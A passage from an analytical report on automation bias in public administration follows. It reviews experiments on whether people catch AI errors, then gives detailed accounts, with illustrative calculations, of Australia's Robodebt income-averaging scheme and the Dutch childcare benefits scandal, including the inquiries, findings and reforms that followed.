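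None of these trials tested whether more time helps by randomly giving some reviewers more of it. In Beck's experiment, workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a claim, whether or not they judged it correctly. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that slower workers missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct claims. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies suggesting that time pressure can increase over-reliance and that accountability to other people can reduce it.

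### Test conditions and real offices

People in an experiment know that someone will examine their work, and the Colorado trial gives a rare indication of how much difference this might make. Quality reviewers compared questions that officials wrote without AI during the trial with those the department had sent in the same cases. They preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the originals 26% of the time. Being watched may have made the officials more careful, but they may also have been better than average to begin with, and they had no backlog. Whatever the reason, a department that tested its staff this way would probably overestimate how well they check for errors in everyday work.

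Experimenters also plant far more errors than a good tool makes. More than half of the scored claims in Beck's experiment were wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a mark that was always wrong, and labelled the marker as either human or AI. The experts were 1,339 teachers in Greece, according to Silicon Canals. Making every mark wrong is an efficient way to compare the labels, but it can't reproduce the boredom of approving two hundred sound summaries before a bad one arrives. Gosciak and colleagues found a faint sign that accepting suggestions becomes a habit even within 45 questions: a caseworker's likelihood of accepting the next suggestion rose slightly with the number she had already accepted.

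Other features of the experiments may make people look worse than they would be at work. Gosciak's team chose the most plausible wrong suggestions, and the caseworkers said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The caseworkers could not look up the rules, and 37% failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. Online workers may also care less about the answer than an official would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. This is some reason to expect officials to do better, though wrong suggestions badly misled Gosciak's caseworkers, who were also professionals.

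The greatest gap in these experiments is the type of error they test. A caseworker can recognise wrong advice about food stamps because she knows the rules, but expertise would not tell her that Pettifer's brother has no café. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) comes closer to the problem by using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors, but the checkers were AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5, now an old model, caught 95% of misquotations but only 53% of wrong page references. Software like this might take over part of the checking, but the results don't show how well an official would do it.

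Evidence on officials themselves is therefore limited. No one appears to have published an experiment in which serving officials reviewed AI summaries or draft reasons containing invented facts and researchers counted how many of those facts the officials approved. The Colorado trial had most of what such an experiment needs, including real claims, working officials and reviewers who did not know which drafts involved AI. Its researchers would only have had to add an invented detail to a few of the model's drafts.

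## What the Robodebt inquiry found

Catching an error helps only if somebody corrects it. Robodebt was a scheme through which Australia's government reclaimed money from people who had received welfare benefits. Its software calculated false debts from accurate records, though it did not invent any documents. Government lawyers identified the scheme's central error in 2014, before the scheme began, but officials used the flawed method to raise debts until November 2019. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission into the scheme and reported in July 2023.

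### How averaging produces a false debt

Suppose Nina Farrow, a warehouse worker, earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a tax year. She then loses her job, spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, and reports all this correctly. Australian law bases benefit on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. Under a simplified version of the rule, claimants lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150. Farrow had no income while she was on benefit, so she owes nothing.

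The tax office may know only that an employer paid someone A$26,000 in a year. Income averaging divides this by the year's 26 fortnights and assigns A$1,000 to each.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Averaged income above A$150 | Irrelevant, as she received no benefit | A$850 |
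| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | A$425 |

Thirteen overpayments of A$425 add up to a debt of A$5,525. The real scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring Farrow's bill to A$6,077.50.

The calculation would be right for somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and declared none of it. That person and Farrow have the same annual total, so nobody can tell them apart without payslips or the employer's records. The real system averaged earnings over the employment period the employer had reported. Exact dates would have prevented the error in Farrow's case, but employers could report the whole tax year instead.

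Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, had evidence of the problem in 2014. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an internal analysis from that year in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging income differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially unlikely to earn evenly across a tax year, because the tax year doesn't coincide with the academic year.

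### Removing the staff checks

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it used to treat a mismatch only as a reason to look into a file. According to the report's overview chapter, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give details. An officer who obtained Farrow's pay records would have seen that her wages stopped halfway through the year. Officers seldom averaged a person's income, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the pay was steady.

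Robodebt removed most of the staff work involved in reviewing possible overpayments. The department had identified 866,857 of them from three tax years. Reviewing them at the old pace would have taken 43 years. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

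Holmes considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. But in 2015, before the online system was ready, staff ran a manual version of the scheme and also raised debts from averaged income when people did not reply. After a public outcry in early 2017, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. This added a person to the process but kept the averaging method. An employee who performed that step without asking for payslips would still have arrived at A$5,525.

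Some staff saw the problem, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, who told her supervisor and others in early 2016 that the process could not find all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy. In January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, who in Holmes's view failed to engage with her concerns.

### The burden on recipients

The letter to Farrow might arrive up to five years after she lost her job. It would direct her to a website where she could confirm that her employer had paid her A$26,000 that year. This was true, so she might well confirm it. She would get no warning that the system would then spread the money over the whole year and raise a debt.

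To dispute the department's figure, a recipient would need old payslips, but at the start of the scheme the department said on its website that people had to keep them for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. The scheme's designers had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online.

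People who did not reply got the same result as those who confirmed. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, and many people had since moved. In two 2015 pilots covering 2,600 people in total, about 60% did not respond. Officials could therefore have expected averaging to determine most of the debts once the system was running. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

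The debt notices did not explain the calculation. Farrow would have seen the total but not the division by 26, which she needed to know about to explain why the total was wrong. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector working on commission. The department could also seize tax refunds, and in 2018 a later minister approved a proposal to stop some debtors from leaving the country. Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had been caught up in the scheme and died by suicide. Holmes was confident there had been other such deaths.

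### Legal advice that changed nothing

Social Services, a separate department, was responsible for benefits law and policy. When Human Services proposed the scheme in late 2014, Social Services' lawyers advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. In a February 2015 briefing, officials told Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, that the scheme would need new legislation. He signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that officials should develop the proposal and work on the legal change.

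On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved the plan, relying on a proposal that wrongly said no new legislation was needed. Officials at Human Services had responded to the objection by removing the word "averaging" from the proposal, although the plan still used averaging. The new text falsely said that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The necessary legislation would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and Holmes thought it would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

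The departments received or requested further advice over the next four years.

| Date | Advice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asked whether averaging was lawful | Holmes found that Campbell told officials to stop working on the answer |
| January 2017 | A lawyer at Social Services advised that averaging was open to the department "as a last resort" | Social Services used this to defend the scheme |
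| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised, in draft, that averaging was not permissible | Social Services paid the bill and never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised, in draft, that averaging had no basis in statute in the case of a woman with irregular pay | Officials took five months to brief the Solicitor-General for a further opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings | The responsible minister learned of the opinion five weeks later, and averaging as the sole basis for debts ended in November |

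The "last resort" advice cited no statute or case. Holmes concluded that its author, who had also worked on the 2014 advice, wrote it under pressure from a colleague who needed a legal justification. Refusing would have taken unusual firmness, because by then the department had sent debt notices to tens of thousands of people.

### Tribunal rulings that helped one person at a time

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which decided cases afresh on the facts. Several of its members ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. In one such ruling, on 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor, ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

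If Farrow had understood the calculation and had the confidence to appeal, she might have got rid of her A$5,525 debt. The department generally did what the tribunal ordered in the individual case but went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal Carney's ruling, because a department lawyer had concluded that the ruling contained no legal error and gave no grounds for appeal. It also did not tell other tribunal members about the ruling. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so neither those members nor later claimants could easily find it.

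The department argued that tribunal members disagreed with one another and that it was free to prefer those who accepted averaging. Holmes thought the disagreement was a reason to appeal and settle the question. The law also required Social Services to give due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. When the Federal Court approved a settlement for the scheme's victims in 2021, it said much of their hardship could have been avoided "had the Commonwealth paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or appealed them, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*.

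Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt as nil, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging. It settled Amato's case in November, but the court still declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

### What officials told the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began examining the scheme in January 2017. At a meeting on 16 January, officials from Social Services did not mention the 2014 advice. In February, the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis for averaging, and the department sent only the new "last resort" advice.

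By then Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the 2015 briefing that Morrison had signed. The briefing referred to new legislation, so the Ombudsman asked another question, and on 1 March Social Services handed over both sets of advice. It said that Human Services had adjusted the process after 2014 so that people could correct the tax office's figures, and that this had removed the need to change the law. But the plan had always included that opportunity. The explanation also made little sense, because the chance to correct a figure does not make an uncorrected one lawful.

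The head of Social Services then signed a letter saying the department was satisfied that the scheme met legal requirements. Holmes accepted that he did not know about the 2014 advice but found that he had not asked. The Ombudsman relied heavily on his assurance. Its April 2017 report criticised technical problems in the scheme but concluded that the rules captured the legal requirements and that the scheme raised accurate debts from the available information.

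Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report as independent proof that the scheme was lawful, though the report repeated the department's own assurance. Michael Keenan, who became minister for human services that December, was briefed that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's capacity to determine debts accurately.

The Ombudsman's office shares some of the blame. It had seen the 2014 advice before it reported, and the law allowed it to demand missing documents and answers. Holmes criticised it for not using those powers and not getting its own legal advice. In 2019 the office drafted a passage about doubts over the scheme's legality, but removed it after the new head of Human Services objected that the legal position was "not uncertain". She received the government solicitors' draft advice two weeks later and did not correct her statement.

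### The government's case for the scheme

The government had a reasonable aim. Claimants with irregular work make mistakes in reporting their earnings, and some had been overpaid. Ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money. They and their departments also said that averaging was a long-standing practice, that officials used it only when a claimant had not supplied better information, and that the averaged figure was then the best evidence available.

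Holmes accepted that some recipients had been overpaid and that averaging was not always unlawful. But officials had previously used averaging sparingly and with supporting evidence, and that history did not justify using it alone against hundreds of thousands of people. A person's silence also proves nothing about her wages. If Farrow never receives the letter, her failure to reply doesn't make it any likelier that she earned A$1,000 in a fortnight when she was unemployed. Holmes wrote that the "best evidence available" has no special legal status, because the evidence must be able to support the decision. The department could often have got better evidence by asking the employer.

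Human Services also said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, a term the department rejected. Many of the debts came from averaging, and the 80% would have included Farrow, so neither figure is a good measure of accuracy.

The scheme also lost money. Holmes found that the government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22 but saved an estimated A$406 million. Running the scheme, suspending it and winding it back cost about A$971 million, leaving a net loss of A$565 million. She also found that there was very little fraud in the welfare system, although ministers had often spoken of fraud and honest mistakes together.

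### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund everyone who had paid an averaged debt and cancel the unpaid debts. This meant returning A$746 million to about 381,000 people, just under A$2,000 each on average, and writing off A$1.751 billion. In July 2023 the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* put the number of victims at more than 500,000. That figure is presumably higher because it includes people who never paid what the department demanded.

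Refunds did not compensate people for having had to come up with the money. The government settled a class action in November 2020, and the Federal Court approved A$112 million in compensation the following June. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### The formula and the officials

Averaging would have produced Farrow's false debt even if every official had been honest. The two compliance staff who helped devise the scheme were not lawyers, and they misread a provision that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. Holmes found no evidence that they knew then that their plan was unlawful. If their misreading had been the only failure, the first legal advice or the 2014 comparison with manual calculations should have ended the scheme.

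Concealment kept the formula in use. Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. About 100,000 people had received averaged debts through the online system by then, so most of the scheme's victims probably received theirs later. By that point some officials were hiding what they knew, and others were avoiding questions whose answers they might not like.

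Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal watchdog that had just begun work. In June 2024 the commission decided not to investigate, essentially because it thought an investigation would not add value in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). But it opened an investigation in April 2025 and published the result on 11 March 2026.

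The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

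The National Anti-Corruption Commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities, and much of its evidence consisted of admissions that a criminal court could not use. It therefore did not refer either official to prosecutors, and the findings are not criminal convictions.

The watchdog cleared the other four only of corruption, not of doing their jobs poorly. Holmes had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why a plan that needed legislation in February supposedly no longer needed it in March. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the watchdog blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. Holmes had also found that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, though Campbell called it an oversight. A minister or department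 head can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, and the anti-corruption law was never likely to apply to most of the people who let the scheme continue.

### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Holmes had nearly a million government documents but still struggled to establish who had decided what. Her report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes emails at length because there was so little direct evidence of what happened, according to an outline of the report.

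The commissioner identified several decisions and conversations that officials should have documented, including the decisions to stop work on the acting head's request for legal advice and to pay Clayton Utz without finalising its advice. Human Services had also hired the consulting firm PwC to help fix the scheme, and nobody recorded why the department never took delivery of PwC's nearly finished, critical report. In early 2017 the government's legal coordination office asked Human Services' chief lawyer whether the scheme raised a significant legal issue that she had to report. The office then dropped the matter without making a note of the conversation, although an email confirming her answer would have taken two minutes.

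Some of these gaps may have been convenient. In 2015, staff wrote a briefing on the pilot's poor results, but a manager stopped it from going to Campbell. Holmes thought Campbell might have heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or that Campbell's staff might have been afraid to give her bad news.

The missing records concerned people's decisions much more than the software's calculations. A complete system log would have been enough to reproduce Farrow's A$5,525 exactly, but not to establish who removed averaging from the Cabinet proposal or why the Clayton Utz advice stayed in draft.

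Holmes recommended standards and training for documenting important decisions and discussions. At the time, no specific policy required public servants to document important conversations. She also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with any agency under investigation.

### The recommendations on automated decisions

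The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. Under that framework, departments would have to tell people in plain language that they use automated decisions and how the process works. People would have a clear way to seek a review, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The report also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness, bias and ease of use.

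Access to the rules would probably have helped most. Anyone who had been unemployed for a few months could have tested the averaging formula with a calculator and found the false debt. People could already seek review, and the tribunal reached the right answer, but its decisions did not stop the scheme. Holmes therefore also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions, and that the departments tell senior officials about significant rulings. An auditing body might have caught the error, but the Ombudsman was also supposed to be independent, and a new auditor could accept a department's assurances just as easily.

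### What had changed by late 2026

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, either fully or in principle. On automated decisions, it promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditing body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Holmes had asked it only to consider them.

Other reforms moved faster. Parliament replaced the tribunal with a new one in October 2024 and revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that oversees the appeals system, as Holmes had recommended. A bill described in iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* required public servants to assist the Ombudsman and made it an offence to withhold reasonable help. By March 2026, according to the anti-corruption watchdog, the government had implemented the recommendations on Cabinet budget proposals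 and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The watchdog thought this should prevent the same kind of corruption and recommended nothing further.

Those reforms would make it harder to hide a legal problem from Cabinet or the Ombudsman, but they don't set general conditions for automated decisions. The government consulted the public on a framework for such decisions between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025) and published a summary of the responses in August 2025. In July 2026 it announced that the attorney-general would lead work on developing a framework for federal agencies (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

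Meanwhile, individual laws continued to authorise automation. *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal legislation, says that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes administrative decisions under an act. Parliament would therefore have to consider a fully automated scheme. The rule does not seem to cover software that only calculates or drafts for an official who makes the final decision. In June 2026 Santow and Sacher (2026), a former human rights commissioner and a colleague, criticised a bill that would allow automated decisions in the national disability insurance scheme with few safeguards. They wanted the bill to specify which decisions were safe to automate and to provide effective oversight and review.

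On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill to create the framework. The bill would implement both of Holmes's recommendations on automated decisions across federal departments and agencies, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Kate Chaney (2026) reported that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards. A spokesperson for the attorney-general said consultations were continuing. More than three years after Holmes reported, Australia still had no general law setting out when a federal agency may automate a decision and what it must tell the person affected.

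## What the Dutch benefits inquiries found

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim childcare benefit, a government contribution to the cost of a nursery or registered childminder. For about ten years until 2019, the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small gaps in their paperwork and treated many of them as fraudsters. In Robodebt the government got people's income wrong, but here the gaps were often real. Officials wrongly concluded from them that the parent had no right to any benefit and had probably meant to cheat.

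A committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020. It published its findings a month later in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), and the government resigned in January 2021. The committee blamed parliament and the cabinet for passing a harsh law, the Belastingdienst for running the benefit as a mass process, and the administrative courts for upholding the result. A second committee examined fraud policy more broadly and reported in February 2024.

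### How a missing €600 became a debt of €12,000

Ilse Bakker, a fictional hospital cleaner, has a childcare bill of €15,000 for the year. Because her income is low, the benefit covers 80% of this, or €12,000, and she must pay the other €3,000. Toeslagen, the division of the Belastingdienst that runs the benefit, pays the €12,000 in advance. Two years later it asks for proof of payment, and she has proof for all but €600 of her share.

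| | Strict reading of the law | Proportional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare costs she can prove | €14,400 | €14,400 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | €0 | €11,520 (80% of €14,400) |
| Amount to repay | €12,000 | €480 |

Toeslagen used the strict reading until late 2019. Bakker could not hand the €12,000 back because she had spent it on childcare. A missing signature could have the same result as a missing payment. The poorest parents received the highest benefits, so they faced the largest repayment demands, often covering several years at once. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second committee, quoted a mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, when he presented its report. The Belastingdienst had told her to repay €125,000.

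The law did not say what should happen to a parent who met most but not all of the conditions. In 2004 the Raad van State (Council of State), which advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause to let officials make exceptions. The government refused, essentially because it wanted Toeslagen to work mechanically and thought exceptions would slow it down. In 2009 Toeslagen asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel the whole benefit when a parent had not paid her contribution. He said the strict reading could be argued, but he advised that officials should assess each case individually and saw room for a proportional approach. Toeslagen chose the strict reading and sought to have the courts confirm it.

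### How officials labelled parents as cheats

A parent who owed money could usually ask for a personal payment plan. Toeslagen would set a monthly amount she could afford and stop collecting after two years, although it could deduct the remaining debt from her benefits and tax refunds for another three years. But it refused a plan if it believed the debt was due to "intent or gross negligence". Bakker would then have to repay the full €12,000 in 24 instalments of €500. If she fell behind, the Belastingdienst could seize her car or force the sale of her home. A debt counselling service could also turn her away because of that label.

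Officials gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later checked a sample and concluded that 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. Officials had not properly recorded a reason or adequately explained the label to the parent, or there was no clear intent or gross negligence. One common reason for the label was that a parent had reported late that her child had left childcare.

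In February 2016 an internal memo proposed giving the label, without any check, to everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit. This would have let staff deal quickly with 7,000 requests for payment plans. In December 2020 it was still unclear whether Toeslagen had adopted the proposal. If it had, Bakker's debt of €12,000 would have been enough to mark her as a cheat, even though nearly all of it came from the strict reading and not from anything she had done.

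The label is the closest thing in the affair to fabricated output. It was a claim about what a parent had been thinking, often with no recorded basis, and people outside the Belastingdienst relied on it.

### The risk model, nationality and the fraud list

From 2011, a new computer system allowed Toeslagen to check more claims before paying them. The system used a risk model to pick out applications that might be wrong. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, using several dozen indicators, whereas Robodebt used fixed rules. Staff then examined the selected applications by hand and could ask for more documents.

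The software therefore helped decide whom to check, while officials applied the strict reading, set benefits to zero and judged parents' intentions. Selection still mattered a great deal. A project proposal from the social affairs ministry said that most parents using childminding agencies had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets. If that was true, a strict check would find a fault in most files, and a parent's best protection was to avoid selection. A parent with the same missing €600 as Bakker could keep her €12,000 because nobody had checked her file.

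One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that this use of nationality, which lasted from at least March 2016 to October 2018, was discriminatory.

Officials also kept nationality data outside the model. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the Belastingdienst had an Excel file of parents' second nationalities, according to the tax publisher Nextens. A nursery in Almere complained that half its parents had lost their benefit and that nearly all of them were of foreign origin. A Dutch citizen's second nationality has no bearing on her right to childcare benefit, and the Belastingdienst should have deleted the data in January 2014. Computable, a technology news site, reported that the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million as head of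 the Belastingdienst.

The fraud list, a separate database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, held the Belastingdienst's suspicions about some 270,000 people, many of whom had done nothing wrong. Most of it was information entered by staff rather than predictions by a model. The Belastingdienst shut the list down in February 2020, and the data protection authority fined it €3.7 million in April 2022.

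The Raad van State is also the highest court for disputes about childcare benefit. In *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), its judges reviewed the court's own rulings and noted that the risk profiles, the nationality data and the fraud list had not come up on appeal, because parents had not complained about them. Few parents could have complained, since they did not know these things existed.

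### Stopping benefits for a whole group

The case that exposed the affair began with human investigators. In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had claimed housing and health benefits using false addresses. In response, the Belastingdienst set up a team called CAF to pursue middlemen who organised large-scale fraud. Toeslagen also received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it saved the same amount every year by reducing unjustified payments.

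The team's eleventh investigation, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 Toeslagen stopped paying benefits to 232 families who used the agency, before looking at them individually. Investigators consulted the fiscal police and prosecutors and concluded that the agency had not committed fraud. Toeslagen still required nearly all the parents to repay their benefits for 2012, 2013 and 2014.

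Senior officials knew that this approach would catch innocent people. They described it as "80% wrong, 20% right", but had no data to support those figures. By their own guess, about 46 of the 232 families would have done nothing wrong. In 2015 the officials made a note to raise this dilemma with their ministers. The note stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, with no record that anyone acted on it.

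### Missing, withheld and blacked-out documents

Toeslagen asked the CAF 11 parents for evidence and then rejected it without saying which documents were missing or inadequate, so parents who wanted to object had to guess what was wrong. Staff repeatedly asked for the same documents and left some objections unanswered for two years. In late 2019, parents who had asked for their files received many pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

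Parents who went to court did not always get a complete file either. Some told the Raad van State that documents they had sent to Toeslagen were missing from the papers before the judges. Outside investigators later found that the Belastingdienst had withheld some documents. The Raad van State said that this had not become apparent in the appeals it heard, but judges can easily fail to notice that a document is missing if they have never heard of it.

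*Ongekend onrecht* found a similar pattern in the information that officials gave to MPs and to people making freedom of information requests. In several cases, the legal or political result officials wanted had led them to release information late, in part or not at all. The inquiry committee also had trouble getting documents and found that ministries differed widely in whether they kept ministers' handwritten comments.

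### The Palmen memo

On 8 March 2017 the Raad van State ruled that Toeslagen had acted carelessly and broken its own rules when it stopped the benefit of a CAF 11 parent. Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at Toeslagen, had been studying the case for four months at its managers' request. Five days after the ruling, she sent them a memo saying that Toeslagen had acted reprehensibly. She advised it to compensate the parents, and asked how it could have stopped the benefits of 300 people on the wrong legal basis and without working instructions.

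| Date | What happened to the memo |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2017 | Managers discussed how to proceed but not the substance, and nobody filed the memo with the minutes |
| August to November 2017 | Officials did not mention it when they advised two successive state secretaries about the same case |
| June 2019 | Staff used it in a factsheet for the state secretary but left it out of the next set of factsheets |
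| March 2020 | Government auditors received it three days before publishing their report, which did not mention it |
| 20 October 2020 | Parliament received it without its most important passages |
| 4 December 2020 | Parliament received the full text, after an MP on the committee had read the missing advice aloud at a hearing |

In August 2017 the national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, published similar conclusions about CAF 11 and recommended an apology and compensation. The following month an MP asked whether the abrupt stop had caused parents unnecessary harm. Eric Wiebes, the state secretary responsible for the Belastingdienst, replied that there was no sign of this. Three years later he told the committee that his answer had been "idiotic".

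Gerard Blankestijn, then the director of Toeslagen, said he saw nothing strange in leaving the memo out of the advice to ministers, because he thought Toeslagen was already doing what the ombudsman wanted. But Toeslagen had not accepted Palmen's main recommendation. It invited the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, to discuss a solution and then asked her for more documents. In December 2024 Palmen became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

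### Eight years of judgments

The Raad van State accepted the strict reading from 2011 until October 2019. The reading looked sensible in the first cases because many parents could not prove they had paid for any childcare, and one family could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 it had received. The judges also gave weight to parliament's refusal to add a hardship clause and to the need to prevent fraud.

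From late 2012 the judges increasingly saw parents who could prove most of their costs. The judges had by then interpreted the law as leaving no room for a proportional result, and they applied that interpretation to these parents too. The review describes this as a trap the court had set for itself.

Bolhuis (2021), in *Mens of computer*, notes that most lower-court judges saw little room for leniency even when they thought the outcome disproportionate, but that a small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the strict reading. The Rotterdam court set out its arguments in a letter to the Raad van State. Judges from both courts discussed the letter in February 2014, but the Raad van State never answered it and did not address the arguments in its rulings.

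The judges did not fully know how their rulings affected families. Civil courts handled debt collection, so the Raad van State saw a demand for €12,000, for example, but not the seizure of a car to collect it. When its judges asked about the consequences, lawyers for Toeslagen told them that parents could get an affordable payment plan unless they were guilty of intent or gross negligence. This reassured the judges, who did not know how freely officials applied that label, or that a plan might ignore some of a parent's other debts.

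Many parents never got a ruling. Parents withdrew 21.2% of their appeals before the hearing, according to figures from the lower courts that shocked Schuurmans (2021), a law professor at Leiden. Some may have reached an agreement with Toeslagen, and others may have given up.

From 2015 the Raad van State also encouraged settlements, which ended about 100 childcare benefit cases. The parents in these cases got a better result than the strict reading allowed. But the court kept no record of the settlements and did not tell the lower courts about them, so the settlements did not help parents in other cases. The judges now believe that settling the worst cases delayed a change to the rule.

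The court abandoned its strict reading of the law on 23 October 2019. In one of the two cases it decided that day, the parents had received €15,937 for 2014 and could not account for €2,174.30 of it. The court held that Toeslagen had to consider whether its demands were proportionate. Parliament had not amended the law, so the court could have reached the same conclusion years earlier, as it acknowledged when it later apologised. Most legal scholars who have since written about the strict reading think it was wrong, though a minority defend it. Few if any of them had criticised it before the court changed its position.

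### Compensation and reforms

In June 2019, after questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, State Secretary Menno Snel learned that the CAF 11 investigation was based on thin evidence. An advisory committee concluded in November that Toeslagen had shown institutional bias. By Christmas, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation.

By 2025 about 69,000 parents had applied for compensation over the benefits scandal, and the government had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum payments come to about €1.2 billion. Parents with greater losses can claim more, but many have waited years for an assessment, partly because officials have to reconstruct what happened from incomplete files.

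The rule was much quicker to fix. In December 2019 the government began calculating childcare benefit from the costs a parent had paid, which would have reduced Bakker's debt to €480. Parliament then added the hardship clause that the government had rejected in 2004, along with an explicit duty to act proportionately.

Changes to general administrative law have been slower. In February 2022 the Raad van State announced that it would examine more closely whether government decisions of all kinds were proportionate. A draft bill the government published in 2023 would strengthen the duty to make proportionate decisions and make it easier for people to correct mistakes in their dealings with the state.

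The government also opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, where authorities describe the algorithms they use and why. If Toeslagen had published an honest entry about its risk model, parents or journalists might have asked about the citizenship indicator years earlier. But Bakker could not have learned from the entry why Toeslagen had selected her. The entry also would not have covered the Excel file or the strict reading, because neither was an algorithm.

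The second parliamentary committee did not think the reforms had gone far enough. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") (Tweede Kamer, 2024), traced much of the harm to bad choices in how laws were designed, introduced and amended. The committee warned that another such scandal could happen tomorrow. Stultiens (2024), an opposition MP, quoted that warning in October when he asked why the government was taking so long to respond. The outgoing cabinet had left the reply to its successor, and the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2024) sent it in December, more than nine months after the report.

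### How far the comparison with fabricated output holds

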